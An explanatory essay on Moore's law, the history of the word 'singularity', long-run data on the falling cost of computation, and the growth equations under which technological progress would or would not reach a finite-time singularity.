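# Moore's law, the singularity and what would make growth accelerate

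## Moore's law, exponential growth and the meanings of singularity

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals, roughly every two years since the mid-1970s. It is named after Gordon Moore, an American engineer who co-founded the chip maker Intel. The technological singularity is a hypothetical change in history that machines more intelligent than people would bring about. Exponential growth gets steeper over time but remains finite at every date, so decades of exponential improvement in computers do not imply that the curve must at some point shoot up without limit, as popular accounts often claim. The writer who did most to spread the word "singularity" did not rely on that claim.

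### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time. Suppose the number of components per chip is 1,000 today and doubles every two years. It reaches 2,000 after two years, 32,000 after ten and 1,024,000 after twenty. The doubling time stays at two years, and the growth rate, meaning the yearly increase as a percentage of the number at the start of the year, stays at about 41%. The absolute increase grows from 1,000 components in the first two years to 512,000 in the last two.

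In symbols, exponential growth is x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T), where x₀ is the starting amount and T the doubling time. Equivalently, dx/dt = k·x, with k = ln 2 / T, or about 0.35 per year in the example. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes technological progress this way in *Predictions from philosophy?* (1997), with a growth rate "proportional to the size already obtained". His "growth rate" is dx/dt, the absolute increase per year, rather than the percentage rate k. The word "acceleration" is ambiguous because it can mean a rise in dx/dt, which happens on every exponential curve, or a rise in k, which is constant on such a curve.

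Taking logarithms turns the formula into log₂ x = log₂ x₀ + t/T, a straight line with slope 1/T. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1,000 to 2,000 is as high as the step from 512,000 to 1,024,000, and the quantity climbs one such step every T years. A straight line therefore means a constant percentage growth rate. The line bends upward when that rate rises and downward when it falls.

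The formula also gives a finite number for every date. In the example, the count reaches a trillion after about 60 years and a trillion trillion after about 140.

### What Moore claimed

In 1965 Moore was director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, which carry many electronic components on one piece of silicon. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, observed that adding components to a simple circuit makes each one cheaper, because they all share the same silicon and package. Past a certain point, the cost per component rises, because a chip with more components is more likely to have one that fails, and the manufacturer must then throw the chip away. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some number of components in between, which in 1965 was about 50.

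That number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore saw no reason why it should not keep doing so for at least ten more years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975. (Doubling 64 ten times gives 65,536.) His evidence was thin. The Computer History Museum's page *1965* records that he drew his trend line through five data points, for chips developed between 1959 and 1964.

The doubling concerned the component count, not speed or price, although the paper touches on both. Moore remarked that smaller structures could run faster for the same power per unit of area, and he expected the manufacturing cost per component to fall to a tenth by 1970. A tenfold fall in five years is a halving every 18 months, which is slower than the yearly doubling of the component count.

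Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, analyzed the causes of the trend in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). The most complex chip of 1975 had about 65,000 times as many components as the single transistor of 1959, or sixteen doublings in sixteen years. Chip area had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines and spacings had packed components about 32 times more densely, which together account for a factor of 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to better circuit and device design, or "cleverness", as designers stopped wasting area on isolation and wiring. He expected the first two trends to continue, but thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four because the newest memory chips had hardly any unused area left. He concluded that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

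The three factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and each cause supplies a separate growth term, a contribution to the overall rate:

| Cause | Factor, 1959–1975 | Doublings | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 | 0.27 |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 | 0.31 |
| Cleverness | about 100 | 6.6 | 0.42 |
| Together | about 65,000 | 16 | 1.0 |

Without the third row, 0.58 doublings a year remain, or one every 21 months, which is close to Moore's rounded figure of two years. The law's most famous revision was therefore a change of slope that resulted from losing one of these contributions. The growth rate of an exponential trend in technology is a sum of such contributions, and the trend stays exponential only as long as the sum stays constant.

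Later usage blurred what the law measures. Intel's *Press Kit* now gives it as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost", which is still close to Moore's version. Others apply it to speed. Moore's colleague David House argued that chip speed doubles every 18 months, while Moore held to 24 months for components, and Bostrom's 1997 paper has processor speed doubling "every 18 months or so". Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* remarks that the law has almost come to stand for whatever people want it to show. Speed and component count diverged in the early 2000s. Clock speeds, the number of cycles a processor runs through per second, levelled off because faster chips produced more heat than they could shed, but manufacturers kept adding components and used them to build several processors side by side.

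Arguments about the singularity usually concern price-performance, the amount of computation that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys, rather than component count. "Moore's-law-type progress" is a convenient name for steady exponential gains in price-performance, whatever the technology.

### What "singularity" has meant

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved, usually because its value grows without limit nearby, as 1/x does near x = 0. The word entered discussions of technology through *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of one of the founders of computing. Ulam, a friend of von Neumann, recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could no longer go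 on in its familiar form.

That sentence is the entire record. It doesn't mention intelligent machines or make clear which of the two men chose the word. Both were mathematicians, and in mathematics an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value, so it approaches no limit, not even infinity. We don't know whether either man had this technical sense in mind, but it would fit a remark about the end of predictable human affairs better than an infinite growth rate would.

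The British statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for the singularity, without using that word, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), a paper usually dated to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

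Good's argument shows that machines would keep improving, but not how fast. If each machine takes a year to design a successor that is 40% better, machines improve by 40% a year, which is exponential growth as steady as Moore's law. An explosion in any stronger sense requires later rounds to be faster or to bring larger percentage gains. Good says that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he gives no argument for this premise.

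Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined the word and the mechanism in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which argued that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence. He named four routes: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that once such entities drive progress, it will be much faster and will include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". Vinge stated the missing premise explicitly, but he supported it mainly by analogy. He argued that people solve problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can try things out in their heads, and that faster minds would differ from us as much as we differ from the lower animals.

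Steady hardware progress plays a modest part in this essay. Three of the four routes depend on better computers, and Vinge used the "amazingly steady curve" of past hardware to estimate a date, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Hardware progress produces the machines, but the singularity is what they do afterwards. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, the essence of the singularity is superhuman intelligence, without which we would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

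Vinge thought that if machine intelligence proved impossible or far harder than expected, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design work that further improvement requires. On this view, some automation of research is necessary just to sustain exponential growth.

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil relies most directly on extrapolating the curve. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expects AI to do everything a human being can do by 2029, and he expects people to have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with it, which he calls the Singularity. He bases this on a "law of accelerating returns", an exponential trend in technological progress. The book explains the name by a function that shoots off toward infinity, in this case the rate of progress. That explanation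 does not fit an exponential trend, because if progress grows exponentially, so does its rate, and both are finite in 2045 and every year after it. A billionfold gain is an enormous change, but it amounts to thirty doublings on an exponential curve. Kurzweil finds the level reached in 2045 significant, but the curve's shape does not change there.

Recent usage also tends to treat the singularity as part of continuous growth. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that we were now in the singularity and described it as part of one exponential curve with no single decisive tipping point. Philosophers tend to keep the older sense of a break. Thorstad (2024) describes the hypothesis as one of a "fundamental discontinuity in human history", after which our fate depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents.

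### Three claims, and nothing infinite

The economist Robin Hanson tried to have the idea examined more strictly. He invited 34 people to comment on it; thirteen did, and Vinge answered them (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Bostrom, one of the thirteen, separated three claims that are usually grouped under the name "singularity". "Verticality" is the claim that progress will become so fast that its curve looks nearly vertical, "superintelligence" that minds far beyond the human level will exist, and "unpredictability" that we cannot know what follows.

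Bostrom observed that Vinge seemed to hold all three claims, but that it was unclear which of them belonged to the definition. For example, it was unclear whether there would have been a singularity if progress went vertical and superintelligence arrived, but people had foreseen the outcome quite well. Bostrom called this a verbal question, but thought it worth settling so that people did not talk past one another. He thought the third claim, that knowledge of the later world is impossible, was probably false. It is much stronger than saying that we have little such knowledge now, and he argued that anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to steer events. People will build the first superintelligences and can influence what they value, and Bostrom thought one could infer a good deal about the resulting world from those values.

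In his replies, Vinge partly conceded the point on unpredictability, saying that a more level-headed view of superhuman minds had come to seem plausible to him. He treated verticality as a likely side effect of superintelligence, not a separate thesis. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had objected that adding a simple "resistive term", a kind of friction, to the equation removes the infinite value and so makes any singularity non-singular. Vinge answered that his version had never implied that anything becomes infinite, and he called the suggestion of infinity probably the greatest weakness of the name. He had chosen the word for its use in general relativity, where it marks a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed.

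In a later message to the same discussion, *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) reduced his position to two points. Superhuman intelligence looks achievable if technical progress continues for some years, and the progress that follows it would be harder to understand than past advances. Neither point includes a growth rate. He left the speed of the transition open, listing three broad possibilities: a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and no singularity at all. In a bet he admitted was foolish, he ranked a very hard takeoff first and no singularity second.

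### What a continued trend can reach

Superintelligence is the only one of Bostrom's three claims that steady growth might deliver, if enough hardware is all it takes. Exponential growth eventually passes any finite threshold, and the date depends little on how high the threshold is. Vinge's 1993 essay contains figures that illustrate this. At a workshop in August 1992, some participants put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the raw power of a human brain. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the shortfall might be as much as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold gap closes in about 20 years and a ten-billionfold gap in about 66. The two gaps differ by a factor of ten million, but the dates differ by only about 46 years.

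The condition about hardware is a large one, though. Vinge expected software to be the tricky part, and in 1998 he sketched a world without a singularity in which the maximum effectiveness of software grows only as the logarithm of hardware power. He did not claim that this was true, and he admitted that "effectiveness" had no clear measure. In that world, if hardware power kept growing exponentially, the maximum effectiveness of software would grow only linearly. Each doubling of hardware power would add the same amount, so the percentage gains would shrink even while Moore's law continued.

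Unpredictability does not depend on the growth curve, since a slow change can baffle people and a fast one can go as forecast. Vertical growth does depend on the curve, and the existing trend would not produce it by continuing. A shorter doubling time makes the line on the logarithmic chart steeper without bending it. For the line to bend upward, the percentage rate must itself keep rising, as it does in hyperbolic growth, whose equation reaches infinity at a finite date. In 1975 Moore broke the growth down into separate terms. The rate fell when one of them gave out, and it would presumably rise if a new one came in. A new term of constant size would steepen the line once but leave it straight, so the term would have to grow along with the technology to keep bending the line. Good and Vinge both had a candidate in mind, machines that take over the design of better machines. Can the old trend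 produce any of the singularities its admirers expect just by continuing, or must those machines first change the process behind it?

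## The cost of computation since 1900

Computation hardly became cheaper in the first decades of the twentieth century, but its price has fallen almost continuously since the mid-1940s. Between 1945 and 2006, the amount of computing a dollar bought doubled every eleven months in the fastest decade and about every three years in the slowest. For the AI chips that companies bought between 2023 and 2025, it doubled about every 1.7 years.

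Price-performance data go back much further than Moore's law and reflect every source of improvement. They can also be used to test directly whether growth has already begun to accelerate. If it has, the line on a logarithmic chart would bend upward decade after decade.

### How to build a long series

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the Yale economist Nordhaus collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from hand calculation to the personal computers of 2006. His unit of computing power is one person with pencil and paper, who can add two five-digit numbers in about seven seconds and multiply them in about 80.

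No single task suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so a long series has to be a chain. Nordhaus used addition time for devices up to about 1944, then instructions per second and formulas based on a machine's specifications, and finally benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs that testers run and time. One of the formulas comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose data several later series reuse:

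computing power = (6 + log₂ memory + word length / 2) ÷ ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8)

The numerator is an estimate of how much information one operation delivers, in bits. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming a machine does seven additions for every multiplication. For Nordhaus's person with a pencil, that average is about 16 seconds.

Small errors at each link of the chain could add up over a gain of many billionfold. To check, Nordhaus had a colleague time 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a Dell computer. Moravec's formula then put the Dell at 470 billion times the power of a person, and the chained index put it at 410 billion. The agreement is reassuring for arithmetic, but it doesn't show how to value tasks such as image recognition, which no earlier machine could do at all. Nordhaus thought his index understated progress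 because it left out this widening range of tasks.

The choice of machine matters more. In late 2005 an Intel Pentium 4 processor cost $218, while the Dell computer that contained it cost $809. The other $591 paid for things such as disk drives, software and assembly, whose prices probably fell more slowly, so a series for whole computers shows less progress than one for processors. The choice also matters in series for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that now do most AI work. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) includes only GPUs that have trained notable AI models or that manufacturers designed for machine learning, and it excludes other kinds of AI chip.

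Estimates also differ in which costs they include. Nordhaus spread the purchase price over the machine's use, assuming 10% real interest, 10% depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year. A $1,000 computer then costs about $200 a year, or ten cents an hour, to which he added operating costs where he had them. Most GPU price-performance series divide performance by the launch price, so they miss later discounts and leave out electricity, buildings and networking. Rental prices include these costs plus the owner's profit, so they can rise when chips are scarce even if newer chips offer more performance per dollar.

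Correcting for inflation makes little difference when progress is fast. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips grew by 49% a year in constant dollars and 45% in current dollars. The correction matters much more for a series that grows only a few percent a year.

Growth rates are also easy to misread because authors report them in different units. Nordhaus uses natural logarithms, so his "69 percent per year", or 69 log points, means a doubling every year. Log points add when several causes contribute, like the doublings in Moore's 1975 breakdown. Other authors use ordinary percentages, base-10 logarithms or the number of years per tenfold gain. The rates below are factors per year or doubling times unless labeled as log points.

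### The break around 1944

Nordhaus fitted a line to the logarithm of the price of computation and let its slope change in 1945 and every ten years after that. The price fell by 0.6 log points a year before 1945, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and by 45 log points a year afterward. When he estimated the date of the break in slope instead of fixing it at 1945, the best fit was 1944, though neighboring years fit nearly as well.

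Mechanical calculators had brought some improvement. An earlier version of the study, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002), estimated the gain over the century before the Second World War at perhaps tenfold. But even in 1946, according to one report, the abacus champion of Japan's postal ministry beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four contests out of five. In the addition contest, he took an average of 75 seconds to add 50 numbers, while the American took 120.

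Computing devices became much faster when electronics replaced moving parts. The median device in Nordhaus's data ran at less than one cycle a second between 1900 and 1939, and at 25,000 cycles a second in the 1940s. Rapid progress therefore began about two decades before Moore's 1965 paper and more than ten years before the first integrated circuits, so the doubling of components on a chip cannot have started it.

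The rate of improvement before the war is less certain. Nordhaus found performance and price data that he considered reasonably reliable for only 12 technologies from before 1940, and estimates for the earliest machines differ by as much as a factor of three. An error of that size matters far more when the total gain is tenfold than when it is in the trillions. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a comparison by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, cites a series based largely on Moravec's data in which computing per dollar rose tenfold every 20 years before the 1940s. That is a doubling every six years, a quarter of the later rate.

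The long series agree fairly well for the period since the 1940s. In the Moravec-based data, price-performance rose tenfold about every five years, and in a series by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom it took 5.6 years. When Sandberg and Bostrom counted only floating-point operations (FLOPs), which handle numbers with a fractional part, a tenfold gain took 7.7 years. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the series share data. Nordhaus took many of his early figures from Moravec, and his figures for later computers came from a collection by John McCallum that Sandberg and Bostrom also used.

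The doubling time varied widely around these averages. In Nordhaus's data, it was about a year and a half after the war, lengthened to 3.2 years between 1975 and 1985, and then dropped to eleven months between 1985 and 1995. Sandberg and Bostrom also found a slowdown in the 1970s and 1980s and a recovery afterwards. Nordhaus could not establish the cause of the slowdown.

Other measures show slower progress in the 1990s than Nordhaus's does. Two academic studies of personal computers that he cites found that real prices fell by 37% to 38% a year in that decade, compared with 57.5% in his own measure between 1990 and 2002. Even two benchmarks run on the same 30 machines over the same eleven months showed different gains, 24% and 38% a year, and inquiries to their publishers turned up no explanation. Progress in the 1990s was almost certainly fast, but the exact doubling time is uncertain.

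### The end of faster clocks

Part of the progress of those years came from rising clock speeds. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why smaller transistors could also be faster. Shrinking a transistor to 0.7 times its former length and width halves its area. Under Dennard's method it also uses half the power, so a square millimeter of chip can hold twice as many transistors, all switching faster, without giving off more heat.

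Clock speeds rose from about 5 million cycles a second in the IBM PC of 1981 to about 2 billion in 2000, a doubling every 2.2 years. Meanwhile, transistors had become so small that current leaked through them, and chips produced more heat than Dennard's rule predicted. Cooling the chips became too expensive. Dennard scaling ended around 2004, and clock speeds levelled off at about 3.5 billion cycles a second.

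In Nordhaus's data, the median clock speed rose by 28 to 30 log points a year between the 1980s and the early 2000s, while the price of computation fell by 61 to 74 log points a year. Faster clocks therefore accounted for roughly two fifths of the improvement. When clock speeds stopped rising, improvement slowed, as Moore had expected in 1975 that it would when "cleverness" ran out.

Manufacturers then put more processors, or cores, on each chip, but the extra cores speed up a job only if parts of it can run at the same time. If a tenth of a program has to run step by step, adding cores can't make it more than ten times as fast. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out this limit in 1967.

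Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. They combined benchmark scores with release prices in 2021 dollars and allowed the trend to change in 2005 and 2015. Computing per dollar grew by a factor of 1.57 a year from 2000 to 2005, by 1.23 until 2015 and by only 1.03 after that. (Their paper prints these rates as 19.5%, 9.0% and 1.4%, but they are base-10 logarithms. Read that way, they add up to the roughly hundredfold fall in cost that the authors report for the whole period.)

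The last figure averages four benchmarks with very different trends. Between 2015 and 2022, the amount of integer work a CPU could do per dollar still grew by about 12% a year, while the price of speed on a single floating-point task rose by about 15% a year. More cores help a computer finish many jobs but do much less for a single one. Coyle and Hampton also suspect that demand from AI and other heavy computing raised prices, and that the pandemic's supply disruptions added to the effect, though the slowdown had begun earlier.

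By then much of the world's computing was moving to GPUs, so the overall rate of improvement depended on how much weight they received. Coyle and Hampton tried three assumptions. If GPUs made up 5% of computing by 2022, the combined index improved by about 4% a year after 2015. It improved by 15% a year if GPUs had the same share as in a list of the top supercomputers, about 45%, and by 21% if their share reached 50% by a different path. Progress in computing after 2015 therefore ranged from almost none to a fair pace, depending on the buyer.

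### Graphics chips and shorter numbers

GPUs draw images by performing the same calculation on many pieces of data at once. Neural networks, the programs behind current AI, consist largely of matrix multiplications, which can be split up in the same way. AI work therefore largely avoids Amdahl's limit, and adding transistors can increase the amount of useful arithmetic a chip does without a faster clock.

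AI chips also became faster by using shorter numbers. Computers commonly store a floating-point number in 64, 32 or 16 bits, in formats called FP64, FP32 and FP16. A number with fewer bits is less precise, but it takes up less memory and needs smaller circuits. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second. In 2016 Nvidia, the dominant maker of GPUs, built FP16 arithmetic into its chips. A year later it added tensor cores, which are circuits specialized for matrix arithmetic. In one clock cycle, each of the first tensor cores could multiply two 4×4 matrices and add a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions.

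*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the two changes together raised FP16 performance about tenfold. It covers 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs released through 2025. Since 2007, peak FP16 performance has grown by 62% a year and launch prices by 15%, so performance per dollar has grown by 41% a year. For FP32, performance per dollar has grown by 31% a year. Both per-dollar figures use current dollars, so correcting for inflation would raise them somewhat.

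Some of the FP16 gain comes from the change of format. GPUs from before 2016 had no FP16 circuits, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used those chips' FP32 performance instead, and the FP16 series includes the one-time benefit of halving the width. Under "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, GPU performance doubles every 1.08 years, but this rate depends even more on format changes because it compares 16-bit operations on older chips with 4-bit operations on newer ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues call the rate inflated, at nearly double their own, and consider it implausible that the numbers can keep getting shorter. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, worth about three doublings of speed, and only two more halvings are possible before the numbers reach a single bit.

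Progress has been worse for users who need high-precision arithmetic. 64-bit floating-point (FP64) performance, which matters for scientific simulation, peaked in Nvidia's top chips in 2022 and has fallen since, because the company now uses the chip space for AI arithmetic.

Much of the disagreement between older GPU studies comes from the number format. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) found that a tenfold fall in price would take 17 years for single-precision (FP32) operations, 10 years for half-precision ones, and only 5 for half-precision operations that combine a multiplication with an addition. The estimates also depend on which GPUs are included. Epoch AI analyzed 470 models released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years overall, every 2.07 years for the models that AI researchers typically used, and every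 2.95 years for the most powerful ones. Coyle and Hampton took Epoch AI's data, let the growth rate change in 2015, and found that GPU progress had slowed as well, from a factor of 1.39 a year to 1.21.

Peak arithmetic speed also measures only part of a chip's work, because the chip must fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that a dollar bought only 9% more memory capacity each year and 8% more bandwidth, the speed at which memory delivers data. The ratio of a GPU's FP16 performance to its bandwidth has grown by about a third a year. A program therefore benefits fully from faster arithmetic only if it keeps increasing how many times it reuses each number it fetches. The cost of running a program that mostly waits for data has fallen at closer to 8% a year.

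### What a dollar bought by the end of 2025

Newer data cover the chips that companies bought. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI divided the total peak performance of the AI chips sold by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. Chips that sell widely therefore count for more. Performance is the number of operations per second multiplied by the width of the numbers in bits, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as wide leaves it unchanged.

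On this measure, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year, from 560 billion to 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar over 2.75 years.

The growth was also uneven. Until mid-2024, performance per dollar rose by 6% a year. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that followed the H100 chip. By the last quarter of 2025, Blackwell chips accounted for almost four fifths of the spending that Epoch AI tracks. Existing chips became cheaper only slowly. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Nearly all the improvement came from new designs, so a chart covering only a year or two may show little growth or very rapid growth, depending on where it falls in the product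 cycle.

A comparison over a longer period avoids that problem. In 2025 dollars, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times as much per dollar. Performance per dollar therefore also grew by 49% a year over those nine years.

A chip's price includes the seller's profit margin. Google's TPU v6e offers about two and a half times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 in these data. But Google does not sell the v6e, and Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas the GB300's price includes Nvidia's margin. If competition reduced that margin, computation would become cheaper even if chips did not improve.

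Rental prices respond to competition as well. Coyle and Hampton tracked Amazon's cloud prices in the United Kingdom from 2010 to 2022, adjusting them for hardware performance. Prices fell fastest around late 2013, when a new competitor entered the British market, and more slowly from the mid-2010s.

So a FLOP was still getting cheaper at the end of 2025, where Epoch AI's series stops because its sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete. The best single estimate for AI chips is about a third less per year for the same peak arithmetic. (The price of reaching a given score on AI tests has fallen far faster, by 5 to 10 times a year according to Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, which hardware alone cannot explain.)

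### Is the curve doubly exponential?

Ray Kurzweil holds that the price-performance of computing has grown faster than exponentially for a century. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) plots the speed per $1,000 of 49 well-known twentieth-century calculators and computers, spanning five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He estimated that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He called this double exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. He considered Moore's law only the fifth stage of the trend and expected a new technology to take over when chips reached their limits.

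The table puts his figures next to the others.

| Series | Period | Factor per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, well-known machines | 1910–1950 | 1.26 | 3 |
| | 1950–1966 | 1.41 | 2 |
| | around 2001 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Nordhaus, all devices | before 1945 | 1.01 | over 100 |
| | 1945–1955 | 1.57 | 1.5 |
| | 1955–1965 | 1.53 | 1.6 |
| | 1965–1975 | 1.44 | 1.9 |
| | 1975–1985 | 1.24 | 3.2 |
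| | 1985–1995 | 2.10 | 0.9 |
| | 1995–2006 | 1.84 | 1.1 |
| AI Impacts, Moravec-based data | before the 1940s | 1.12 | 6 |
| | 1940–2014 | 1.58 | 1.5 |
| AI Impacts, Sandberg and Bostrom's data, instructions | since the 1940s | 1.51 | 1.7 |
| The same, floating-point operations | since the 1940s | 1.35 | 2.3 |
| Coyle and Hampton, CPUs | 2000–2005 | 1.57 | 1.5 |
| | 2005–2015 | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| | 2015–2022 | 1.03 | 21 |
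| Coyle and Hampton, GPUs | 2006–2015 | 1.39 | 2.1 |
| | 2015–2022 | 1.21 | 3.7 |
| AI Impacts, GPUs, single precision | years before 2020 | 1.15 | 5.1 |
| The same, half precision | years before 2020 | 1.26 | 3.0 |
| The same, half precision, combined operations | years before 2020 | 1.58 | 1.5 |
| Epoch AI, 470 GPU models | 2006–2021 | 1.33 | 2.5 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia GPUs, FP16 (current dollars) | 2007–2025 | 1.41 | 2.0 |
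| The same, FP32 | 2007–2025 | 1.31 | 2.5 |
| The same, memory capacity | 2007–2025 | 1.09 | 8 |
| Epoch AI, AI chips bought | 2023–2025 | 1.49 | 1.7 |

Kurzweil's early figures are the hardest to reconcile with the rest. A doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 is a gain of about ten thousandfold, whereas Nordhaus's fitted rates imply about twelvefold over the same years. So few machines exist from that period that the estimate depends heavily on which ones an author picks. An average over those four decades also combines a long flat stretch with the steep gains at the start of electronic computing, so the moderate rate it gives may not have applied at any point in the period.

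It was reasonable in 2001 to see an upward bend. Growth had been slow before the war, faster after it and fastest in the most recent years, where Kurzweil's chart ended.

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued that the common versions of the law, with their fixed doubling times, had not held in the preceding decades. Kurzweil replied in 2003 that a dispute about the doubling time did not refute the exponential growth itself. Nordhaus's price-performance figures are consistent with Tuomi's doubts, since the doubling time in them varied more than threefold between 1945 and 2006. Kurzweil was right that computation kept getting cheaper through several changes of technology. But his reply does not support the stronger claim of doubly exponential growth, which requires the doubling time to keep shrinking and cannot be tested without precise doubling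 times.

The years since 2001 provide a test of Kurzweil's account. According to him, the doubling time of price-performance fell from three years to one in about 70 years, which means the growth rate tripled from 23 to 69 log points a year. If it had kept rising at that pace, it would have reached about 100 log points a year by 2025, and price-performance would now double every eight months.

Instead the rate fell. Nordhaus's figure of 74 log points a year for 1985–1995 is still the highest for any period in the table. The AI chips of 2023–2025 improved by 40 log points a year, less than the 45 for the vacuum-tube and early transistor computers of 1945–1955. These chips are the best case for Kurzweil's argument and a fairer test of it than recent CPUs, since he always argued that a new technology would take over from the old, and GPUs did.

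## Which growth equations end in a singularity

The growth rate of computing per dollar has risen and fallen since 1945 without a lasting upward trend. A mathematical singularity would require more than such a trend, because the rate would have to climb fast enough, as the technology improved, for infinitely many doublings to fit into a finite time.

### The growth exponent

Most models of runaway growth start from one equation:

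dx/dt = k·x^p

Here x is the growing quantity, such as computing per dollar, k is a constant, and p is the growth exponent. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, k·x^(p−1), so p determines how that rate changes as x grows. When p is below 1, twice the technology brings less than twice the progress per year, and the percentage rate falls. When p is 1, it brings exactly twice the progress, and the rate is constant. When p is above 1, it brings more than twice the progress, which is called increasing returns, and the rate rises.

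| p | Effect of a doubling of x on the percentage rate | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | halves it | 2 times | linear |
| 0.5 | cuts it by 29% | 1.41 times | quadratic |
| 1 | none | the same | exponential |
| 1.1 | raises it by 7% | 0.93 times | hyperbolic |
| 2 | doubles it | half | hyperbolic |

The third column shows why the border at p = 1 is so sharp. If p = 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three months. The endless series adds up to two years, by which time x has passed every finite number. With p = 1.1, each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before, and the series still has a finite sum, about 15 times the length of the first doubling. At p = 1, every doubling takes equally long, so the sum is infinite.

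If g is the present growth rate, the singularity lies 1/((p−1)·g) years ahead. At the pace of Moore's law, where g is about 0.35 a year, that is 2.9 years for p = 2, 29 years for p = 1.1 and 290 years for p = 1.01. Published dates therefore depend heavily on the choice of p. Kendiukhov's *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) assumes that processor performance doubles every 18 months and that p becomes 2 once AI is as intelligent as its human engineers. The singularity then follows 2.16 years later. With p = 1.1 and the same initial growth rate, it would take nearly 22 years.

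### Telling a hyperbola from an exponential

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked at what happens when p is only slightly above 1. His note supersedes Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), which included a model in which computers themselves produce the knowledge that makes computers faster. He wrote the exponent as p = (n+1)/n, so that a large n means a p just above 1. With k = 1 and x = 1 at the start, the solution is

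x = (n/(n−t))^n

The denominator reaches zero at t = n, where x becomes infinite. For n = 1 (p = 2), that happens at t = 1. As n increases, the singularity comes later but never disappears. The formula becomes the ordinary exponential, e^t, only in the limit of infinite n.

If n = 10, then p = 1.1 and the singularity comes at t = 10. The hyperbola and e^t start out growing at the same rate, and if that rate is a doubling every two years, one unit of t is about 2.9 years. At t = 1 the hyperbola has reached 2.87 and the exponential 2.72. An analyst who saw only the data up to that point could fit an exponential with a slightly higher rate that stays within 1.5% of the hyperbola. By t = 5 the values are 1,024 and 148, and the difference is obvious, but half the time to the singularity has passed. At t = 9 they are ten billion and about 8,100.

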